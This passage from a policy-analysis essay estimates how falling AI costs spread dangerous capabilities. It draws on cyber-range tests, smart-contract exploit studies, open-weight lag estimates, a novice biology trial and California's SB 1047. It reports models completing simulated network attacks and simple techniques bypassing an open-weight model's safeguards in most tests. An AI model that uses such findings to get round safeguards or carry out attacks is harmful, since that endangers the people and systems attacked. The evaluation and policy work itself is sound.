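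| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt using all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. None of these four models completed the attack in AISI's tests, but there were too few attempts to show that they never would, so their cost per success is unknown. At $85 an attempt, a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost about $280 per success. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours.

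Spending more on tokens also makes longer attacks possible. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. If token prices fell to a fifth of their current level, an attacker with a fixed budget could get the same improvement from the same model.

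The Last Ones is an easy target because it contains deliberate weaknesses, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the successes as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

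Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For someone earning $30 an hour, the cost fell from about 14 hours' pay to less than six.

AISI had expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The missed forecast is a bad sign for any policy that relies on forecasters for warning.

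An attacker could not simply buy this result for $168. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, whereas OpenAI's public versions have safeguards against cyberattacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or security team watching for intruders. But AISI did not try to find the cheapest or most effective way to use the models, and Help Net Security notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results.

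### When the attack has to pay for itself

In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents' attacks on smart contracts would earn and how much they would cost. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The researchers ran every attack in a simulator.

The main test used 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of them. To limit contamination, the researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The models succeeded on 19 of these, or 56%, compared with 2% a year earlier.

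The cost figures come from a different test, on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Checking each contract once with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two exploitable contracts, or $1,738 for each one found, and took $3,694 in simulated money from them. That leaves a profit of $218 before other expenses.

Small changes in price have a large effect on a margin that thin. If each check had cost half as much, the profit would have been $1,956, nine times as high. Lower prices can therefore lead even people who could already afford attacks to make more of them, because less valuable targets become worth attacking. The $1,738 is probably more than a serious attacker would pay, since most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and better screening would avoid some of that spending.

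Xiao and colleagues also measured how many tokens four successive Claude models needed for a successful exploit. Over just under six months, the number fell by 70.2% according to the main text, or 65.8% according to a caption. They also report an average fall of 22% per generation, which seems to be 65.8% divided by the three steps between the four models. But successive falls compound, so three falls of 22% make a total fall of only 53%. A total fall of 65.8% requires about 30% per step.

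### How fast did the cost of these tasks fall?

The official price indices described so far cover computers, chips, cloud services and research, but none covers a dangerous task. The cyber tests allow a few rough cost calculations. AISI compared two pairs of models on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. In the first pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

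The table converts each comparison to a yearly rate. The Zero Energy row assumes about ten weeks between the releases of the two Astra models, from early September to mid-November.

| Comparison | Models | Measured fall | Yearly log rate | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task, Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 | 2 | 2.5-fold in 4 months | 2.7 | 15-fold |
| Cost per task, Opus 4.5 to V4-Pro | 2 | 45-fold in 5 months | 9.1 | about 9,000-fold |
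| Median cost of solving Zero Energy | 2 | 2.6-fold in 10 weeks | 4.7 | about 110-fold |
| Tokens per smart-contract exploit | 4 | 2.9- to 3.4-fold in 6 months | 2.1 to 2.4 | 9- to 11-fold |

Wage growth of 4% a year would add only 0.04 to each log rate measured in dollars. The rates in the first and last rows are close to the 13-fold yearly fall that Emberson and Roodman found for test scores, but this is weak support because three of the four rates depend on only two models and the fourth is based on token counts without prices.

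The 9,000-fold rate compares an expensive American seller with a very cheap Chinese one, so it can't be used to estimate a yearly trend. Much of the gap is probably due to DeepSeek's low price for text that a model has recently processed, because agents reread their own work so often. CAISI listed that price in May 2026 at $0.0145 per million tokens, about a fifth of OpenAI's equivalent price for GPT-5.4 mini. Even if all 100 million tokens had qualified for it, they would have cost $1.45. AISI's later estimate of $1.19 is below that minimum, which suggests that DeepSeek had since lowered its prices.

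The Zero Energy rate also looks less impressive given how much the cost varies between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The same model's median cost was 3.4 times as high, a bigger difference than the one between the two models' medians.

A proper cost index would require running the same dangerous task on every important new model and counting the cost of failed attempts. AISI's simulated networks come closest, but testers move on to a harder network once the best models reliably solve one, so the series of comparable costs ends just as the price becomes worth tracking.

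### Does the user still need skill?

Cheap attacks spread less widely if only experts can carry them out. The research organisation RAND tested this in 2025 by giving people computer-security challenges and access to that year's chatbots. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act as agents. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each one in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a program got stuck.

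The second study had no novice participants, so the two are not fully comparable. The RAND team operated the agent themselves and inferred that a novice could do the same. That seems reasonable for anyone able to install the software, although Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find installation daunting. The challenges also had no active defenders. Even so, the first study's reassuring result lasted less than a year, and it changed because agents began doing the work themselves, not because the same advice became cheaper.

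### How long until anyone can download the capability?

Researchers usually measure this delay by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases. The estimates cover different tasks and models:

| Source | What the researchers compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
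| AISI, earlier tests | Open-weight models of January–September 2025, cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models, length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five subjects | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Open models that run on a consumer graphics card, general tests | 12 months or less |

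AISI based its estimate mainly on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task for each model. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, which tests long attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best cyber model of its time. So on long attacks, V4-Pro's lag was longer than seven months, the top of AISI's range.

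All these comparisons are with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. AISI says its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will catch up with those two.

How far Kimi K3 lags behind the best closed models depends on how reliable the attack has to be. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed five months earlier. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

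Cheap attempts can make up for low reliability if a failure doesn't prevent further attempts. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, which would cost $1,000 at $50 each. Against a defended network, the first few failures might alert the security team and end the attack.

Z.ai released the next major open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that it matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. That would put it at a level closed models had reached before Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help, and they put the delay at four to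 five months. Both estimates can be right, because a model can reach the same threshold as a better one but have a lower average score. However, Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing open-weight models as dangerous.

They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. An attacker would probably need little time or money to remove the safeguards. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could compromise six recent releases of the Firefox browser using about $1,000 of computing. Unlike AISI's networks, Firefox is real software with about 200 million users.

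General estimates are a poor substitute for cyber tests because a model's strengths vary by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to a closed model from four months earlier on cyber tasks and to one from six months earlier overall. On its index of overall ability, which combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026 and a gap of eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the analysis gave three months and seven points.

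The choice of tests can also change the estimated lag for a single model. DeepSeek's own results show V4-Pro level with closed models about two months older. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, found a lag of about eight months.

The gap in capability between open models and the leading models can grow even if the delay in months stays the same or shrinks a little. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February, it revised that to 4.7 months. A model six months behind the leader can complete tasks about 60% as long at the slower rate and about 40% as long at the faster one.

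Even when a model's weights are public, not everyone has the hardware to run it. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, but Epoch AI's estimate of a year or less covers smaller models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Epoch AI based the estimate on GPQA, MMLU, a broader index of test scores and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of these measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone in a laboratory.

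The estimate also leaves out speed. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. A home computer processing 1,000 tokens a second, counting both text read and text written, would take about 20 hours to process that many. At 100 tokens a second, it would take more than eight days.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects that during 2027 open-weight models will gain the ability shown on Zero Energy, according to Diario TI. That would be about four to sixteen months after GPT-6 Astra's release, a range wide enough to include nearly every delay in the table.

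### Biology: a trial with real laboratory work

The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone. The tasks came from synthetic biology with both useful and harmful applications. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

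Access to language models did not detectably help people complete the full set of tasks. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly four and five people.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, if models had truly doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time. After seeing the data, the researchers also estimated that models made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no effect and even a decrease. A modest benefit is plausible on this evidence, but a very large one looks unlikely for novices using the models of the time.

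Those models date from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since. RAND's computer-security result from the same year was out of date by April 2026. Biology results may not date as quickly, because an agent that can operate a computer still can't do a novice's pipetting. Better models might still help novices by spotting mistakes or explaining why an experiment failed. AISI reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. These comparisons don't measure how many more novices would finish the work with a model's help.

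Access to the advice is less of an obstacle. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Biological work also involves costs that have little to do with AI. Sequencing, which reads DNA, became about 1.84 times cheaper each year between 2001 and 2025. Synthesis, which makes DNA to order, has fallen in price more slowly. Someone who needs a physical piece of DNA still has to pay for synthesis, so the two prices aren't interchangeable.

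Suppose a project costs $50,000, of which $500 goes on AI, $4,500 on DNA and other materials, and $45,000 on skilled labour and laboratory time. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would save $462, less than 1% of the total. Halving the cost of materials would save almost five times as much. AI would make a big difference to the total only if it reduced the cost of labour and laboratory time, by letting novices do a specialist's work or by preventing expensive failures.

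## Do falling dollar prices overstate or understate the spread?

Falling dollar prices understate the spread of a dangerous capability when a computer can do nearly all of the work, and overstate it when the work also needs a laboratory, scarce materials or people whom AI cannot replace. For most capabilities, using prices to measure spread introduces several errors at once, and inflation, which economists usually correct for first, is one of the smallest.

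| What the dollar price leaves out | Effect on the estimated spread | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Understates | 3–4% a year |
| Wages rising faster than prices | Understates | About 1% in a normal year, slightly negative in 2026 |
| Better models at unchanged prices | Understates | 0.44 a year in logs per token, perhaps 2.5 per question |
| Distillation | Understates | 33-fold less training computation in one early case |
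| Free downloads | Understates | About 8,000-fold, once, for a week's use of a $100 million model |
| Skill, materials and time | Overstates | Total cost falls by 20% at most if AI is 20% of it |
| Failures and retries | Overstates | Tenfold if one attempt in ten succeeds |
| Test gains that don't carry over | Overstates | 0.17 to 0.51 a year in logs, from one check for contamination |
| Access controls | Overstates | Anything from a few months' delay to complete exclusion |
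| Minimum outlay | Overstates | $16,000 for a workstation card, about $600,000 for an eight-chip server |
| Low local wages | Overstates | 15 times as many hours of work at $2 an hour as at $30 |

These errors can't simply be added up, because some grow every year and others happen once. To compare them, we can convert a one-off factor F into years of falling prices with ln(F) / g, where g is the yearly log rate of decline. A tenfold increase in cost from failed attempts equals 11 months of falling prices if prices fall 13-fold a year, and four and a half years if they fall by 40% a year. Earning $2 an hour instead of $30 puts a buyer 1.1 years behind at the faster rate and 5.3 years behind at the slower one.

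Some of the errors also depend on which price we start with. Tracking the posted prices of existing models misses the arrival of better ones. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold rate already includes better models and shorter answers, so adding the third row to it would count the same progress twice.

### Inflation against quality

US consumer prices rose by 22% in five years, or about 4% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. Wages normally rise a little faster than prices, but NPR's *Hiring jumps* (2026) reported that average wages rose by only 3.1% in the year to October, while inflation had reached 3.7% in September. The labour price of AI therefore fell slightly more slowly in 2026 than its price adjusted for inflation. The difference of about half a percentage point a year is far too small to affect any conclusion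 about AI.

Roodman and Bye illustrate the 13-fold rate with a $50,000 car whose price drops to $296 in two years. Correcting for inflation of 3.7% a year would lower the $296 to $275.

The correction matters more when prices fall slowly. In the earlier example, a task costs $10 million and a group can spend $10,000. The table shows how long the group has to wait at three rates of price decline, first with a constant budget and then with one that grows by 3% a year to keep pace with inflation.

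| Yearly fall in price | Log rate | 3% inflation as a share of that rate | Wait, constant budget | Wait, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (fixed test score) | 2.56 | 1% | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 40% (ability-adjusted token price) | 0.51 | 6% | 13.5 years | 12.8 years |
| 7% (existing models only) | 0.07 | 42% | 99 years | 69 years |

At the fastest rate, adjusting for inflation shortens the wait by 11 days. Changing the quality adjustment has a much bigger effect. The wait is 99 years based on the price of existing models, 13.5 years based on the price of a given ability, and 2.7 years based on the cheapest way to answer a question.

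Even within a single study, the uncertainty is larger than the effect of inflation. Zhu's estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, depending on how he treats errors in the ability scores and which tests he includes. Those rates imply waits of 20 years and 8 years. Starting the data one month later lowers his main estimate from 0.51 to 0.43, which adds two and a half years to the wait. This change in the rate is more than twice as large as the change from 3% inflation.

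An official statistic could easily miss most of this decline. Zhu notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without a hedonic adjustment, to price software for the consumer price index. If it priced AI services the same way, it would probably report a rate close to the slowest in the table. Adjusting that figure for inflation would correct an error of 0.03 a year but leave one of at least 0.4.

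The deflator matters over long periods and when prices hardly move. Real wage growth accounts for the tenfold difference between Nordhaus's two estimates of the fall in the cost of computation since 1850. Zhu's index rose by 0.05 in logs over the seven months to July 2026, and inflation at 3.7% a year would have offset about 0.02 of that, or roughly 40%. If AI prices stopped falling, a budget growing by 3% a year would buy twice as much after 23 years, but a thousand times as much only after more than two centuries.

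The choice of deflator may matter for a stall in prices, but H100 rents rose by 41% between October 2025 and April 2026, which is a sharp increase under any plausible deflator.

### The $100 million threshold in SB 1047

California nearly wrote the smaller correction, for inflation, into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would have covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From January 2026, the state would have adjusted the dollar amount every year in line with California's consumer price index.

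Suppose a developer spends just over $100 million to train a covered model, and inflation is 3% a year. After two annual adjustments, the threshold is $106 million. By the slowest training estimate discussed earlier, in which algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips also get cheaper, a model of the same ability would then cost about $5 million to train. By Scher's median estimate, it would cost about $190,000. Both figures are far below the threshold, so the law would not cover developers who caught up at those costs.

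Indexing the threshold to inflation raises it by 3% a year, but the threshold would have to fall at least 4-fold a year to keep covering the same ability. The effect of inflation is only 1–2% as large as the effect of cheaper training, so dropping the index would hardly have helped.

The bill let a state agency change the operations threshold each year from 2027, taking account of how much computation dangerous models had used. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, and a model had to exceed both to be covered. Lowering the operations threshold to 10^24 would therefore not have brought a $5 million model under the law.

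The dollar test would also have become harder to meet than the original operations test fairly soon. At mid-2024 rents of about $2.35 an hour per H100, 10^26 operations cost roughly $160 million, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. If operations per dollar improved by 45% a year, that cost would drop below $100 million in about 16 months. A developer could then exceed 10^26 operations and still not be covered.

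An earlier version of the bill used something closer to a fixed-ability test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and certain models below that threshold. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a LessWrong commentary, says the clause for smaller models applied to those that developers expected to be as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Amendments replaced that clause with the $100 million test.

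There were good reasons for the change. A capability test would have covered smaller and smaller developers as training became cheaper, and each would have had to predict a model's ability before training it. A dollar threshold is easy to check and spares small companies. The bill's findings say that academic researchers and startups should have access to computation. Indexing makes sense for that purpose because it stops inflation from gradually bringing small developers under the law. A high threshold also fits Pilz and colleagues' expectation that the biggest spenders will usually reach dangerous capabilities first, but it protects less well against a capability that has begun to spread.

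The same index was better suited to another part of the bill, which defined one kind of "critical harm" as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. That threshold would also have risen with consumer prices. Damage is a loss of goods in general, so general inflation is the right adjustment.

The bill addressed downloads more directly than retraining. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it extended some duties to modified copies. But its definition of a derivative covers copies of a model, including fine-tuned ones, and does not mention a separate student model trained on the original's outputs. The bill would therefore probably not have covered a cheap distilled model, although such a model might have inherited much of the ability that made the original dangerous.

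Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Falling prices strengthen this objection, although he did not base it on them. Even if only the largest models are dangerous today, models below the bill's threshold will eventually have the same abilities.

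That does not make the veto the right decision. A law covering the first few developers could have given everyone else time to prepare, and lawmakers could have revised the dollar threshold later. Newsom wanted rules that kept pace with the technology, and neither the indexed threshold nor the lack of any threshold would achieve that.

### When AI is only part of the bill

On the other side of the table, the most important question is how much of a project's cost AI can reduce. If AI makes up a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

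(1 − s) + s / k

Even free AI cannot reduce the total below 1 − s.

| AI's initial share of the cost | Total after AI becomes 13 times cheaper | Total if AI becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 20% | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 17% | 10% |

If computation is 20% of a project's cost, making it free lowers the total by only 20%. Under the Pareto distribution used earlier, with an exponent of 1, the number of actors who can afford the project then rises by 25%. If computation is 90% of the cost, making it free lowers the total by 90%, and the number of actors rises tenfold.

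Rapid declines in AI prices also soon stop reducing a project's total cost by much, because AI becomes a small share of it. If AI starts at 90% of the cost and becomes 13 times cheaper in a year while other costs stay the same, its share falls to 41%. After another year at that rate, its share is 5%. Further price cuts then barely change the total, so the 13-fold rate describes the decline in the project's cost reasonably well for about a year and badly after that.

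One objection to this arithmetic is that it treats AI as a separate ingredient, when AI may replace the others. Suppose a project costs $100,000, of which $20,000 is for AI, $70,000 is for 700 hours of expert work and $10,000 is for materials. If AI becomes free but keeps doing the same job, the total falls to $80,000. If it also takes over all the expert work, the total could fall to $10,000. AI's initial 20% share doesn't show how far the total could fall. That share could even start at zero, because experts are still better, and AI may later do almost all the work.

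Where AI competes with a hired expert, its price relative to the expert's wage is what counts. Let c be the dollar cost of one successful result from AI, w the expert's hourly wage, H the hours the expert would need to do the job, and h the hours needed to check and correct the AI's work. AI is cheaper when

c / w < H − h

AI is cheaper than an expert when its labour price, measured in hours of the expert's pay, is less than the number of expert hours it saves. On AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, a success at $280 costs 2.8 hours of pay for an expert on $100 an hour. The expert would need about 20 hours, so AI is cheaper unless an expert has to spend more than about 17 hours supervising it.

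This reply holds for work that AI can take over. Cost shares from before AI could do that work are misleading, and the labour price is the right measure. It should use the expert's wage, because an average wage would make the AI look too expensive compared with the expert it replaces.

Still, the rest of the project limits how far the total cost can fall. If AI takes over 90% of the expert hours in the example, the other 70 hours cost $7,000 and the materials still cost $10,000, so the project can't cost less than $17,000, however cheap the AI becomes. This minimum depends on how many hours AI can replace, which depends more on its ability and reliability than on its price.

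Once AI is much cheaper than the expert, further price cuts also matter less. If the $280 success became free, it would save only another $280, compared with the $1,720 already saved by not hiring the expert (before any supervision). The important change comes when AI becomes good enough and cheap enough to replace the expert, which is easy to miss in a smooth price index.

Market wages can also understate what AI offers a criminal. Skilled virologists may have a market salary, but very few would help build a weapon at any salary. For an attacker who can't hire one, the effective wage is far above the market wage, and a capable model with no working safeguards provides help that the attacker previously couldn't buy.

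### Cheap attempts, expensive successes

A model can reach a fixed score on a test without being able to complete real work. Roodman and Bye describe benchmarks as an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. For a November 2026 report included in its *Publications*, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of overall ability. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, which also solved AISI's Zero Energy network.

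Those results are compatible. Zero Energy has a definite goal, and a program can check whether the model has reached it, whereas many office tasks depend on judgement and on knowing what a colleague wants. So a 13-fold fall in the cost of a test score may overstate the fall for open-ended work but be fairly accurate for an attack with a clear endpoint. The error therefore varies in size between dangerous tasks, and nobody has measured it for most of them.

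Ignoring retries can bias the estimate in either direction. The price per attempt makes an unreliable capability look more accessible than it is. But if reliability improves from one success in ten attempts to five in ten while the price per attempt stays the same, the cost per success falls fivefold, and a price per token would miss that improvement. Tracking the spread of a capability therefore requires knowing both its current success rate and how that rate is changing.

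Minimum outlays exclude people with very small budgets, since a fall in the price per token doesn't help someone with $1,000 buy a $16,000 graphics card. Renting solves much of this problem, because sixteen H100s cost about $72 an hour at the October 2026 rates discussed earlier, but it also gives the provider a chance to identify the customer. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect customers' identities and payment details, but only when a customer used enough computation to train a covered model. With the same 40% assumption as before, sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations, so people renting chips just to run a downloaded model would have been far below that limit.

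Low wages make compute harder to afford at any given price, but they rarely have much effect on how fast its cost falls. They are a reason to expect dangerous capabilities to reach poorer countries later, though the delay should be shorter for groups that can pool their money or raise it abroad. A worker earning $2 an hour is also a poor proxy for a state-backed team in the same country, whose budget may be unrelated to local wages.

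Access controls can matter more than all these costs, but only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The developer may not know about the model's dangerous capabilities when it publishes them. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. In that case, the capability will have spread before anyone starts measuring how long it takes to spread.

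### One cyber case and one biology case

Kimi K3, whose developer was about to release its weights, completed an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, similar to The Last Ones, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Over three months, a price falling 13-fold a year drops by a factor of 1.9, and one falling 40% a year drops by a factor of 1.14. Inflation changes prices by less than 1% over the same period. The arrival of a model that people could run without its developer's permission mattered far more than any of these changes.

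However, Kimi K3 succeeds in only one in ten attempts, so if each attempt cost $50, a success would cost about $500 on average. That is still only five hours of an expert's pay, for a job that would take the expert 20 hours. An American earning $30 an hour would need to work about 17 hours to pay for it, and someone earning $2 an hour would need to work 250. The price would be a serious obstacle for the person earning $2 an hour, but only a minor one for almost any organised group.

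The experiment by Sperisen and colleagues suggests that skill adds less to the cost than it once did, and the attack needs no special materials. The model can therefore do most of the work, and the cost-share limit has little effect.

For a weakly defended network, then, falling dollar prices understate the spread. This conclusion doesn't extend to a network with an alert security team, where the first few failures could end the attack. Pilz and colleagues also point out that in direct competition, a small advantage over the opponent can be worth a great deal. If companies use better models to fix their systems, an attack of fixed quality will be less effective next year, even if it costs less. For harder targets like Zero Energy, price declines probably overstate access for now, because the models known to have solved it are closed. That could change within days if a developer released an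 open-weight model with the same ability.

In the biology case, a novice tries to complete a difficult laboratory project. AI made up only $500 of such a project's $50,000 cost in the earlier illustration, so a 13-fold fall in the price of AI greatly overstates how much more affordable the project has become.

In the illustrative project, failed attempts add far more to the cost of a success than tokens do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the novices without language models completed the full set of tasks. If each attempt at the project cost $50,000 and succeeded at that rate, a success would cost about $760,000. Making the AI free would lower this to $750,000, while doubling the success rate would lower it to about $380,000 with no change in the AI's price.

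The conclusion for biology could be reversed if models can replace experts. Labour and laboratory time make up 90% of the illustrative budget, and a model that helped novices avoid expensive mistakes could reduce that cost substantially. The trial did not find such an effect, but it was small and tested models from mid-2025.

Specialised biological models, such as the virus-predicting ones that worry Pilz and colleagues, are another possible exception. Training AlphaFold took a millionth of the operations in SB 1047's threshold. For a tool that small, training costs were probably never the main obstacle. Expertise, data and laboratory access would matter more, so a further fall in the price of computation would be a poor measure of how far the danger has spread.

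On current evidence, falling dollar prices overstate how far the ability to do dangerous biological work has spread. This conclusion is less certain than the one about poorly defended networks because nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. If one found that many more novices finished the work, the price of AI relative to a biologist's wage would become a much better guide to the spread than AI's share of the laboratory budget.
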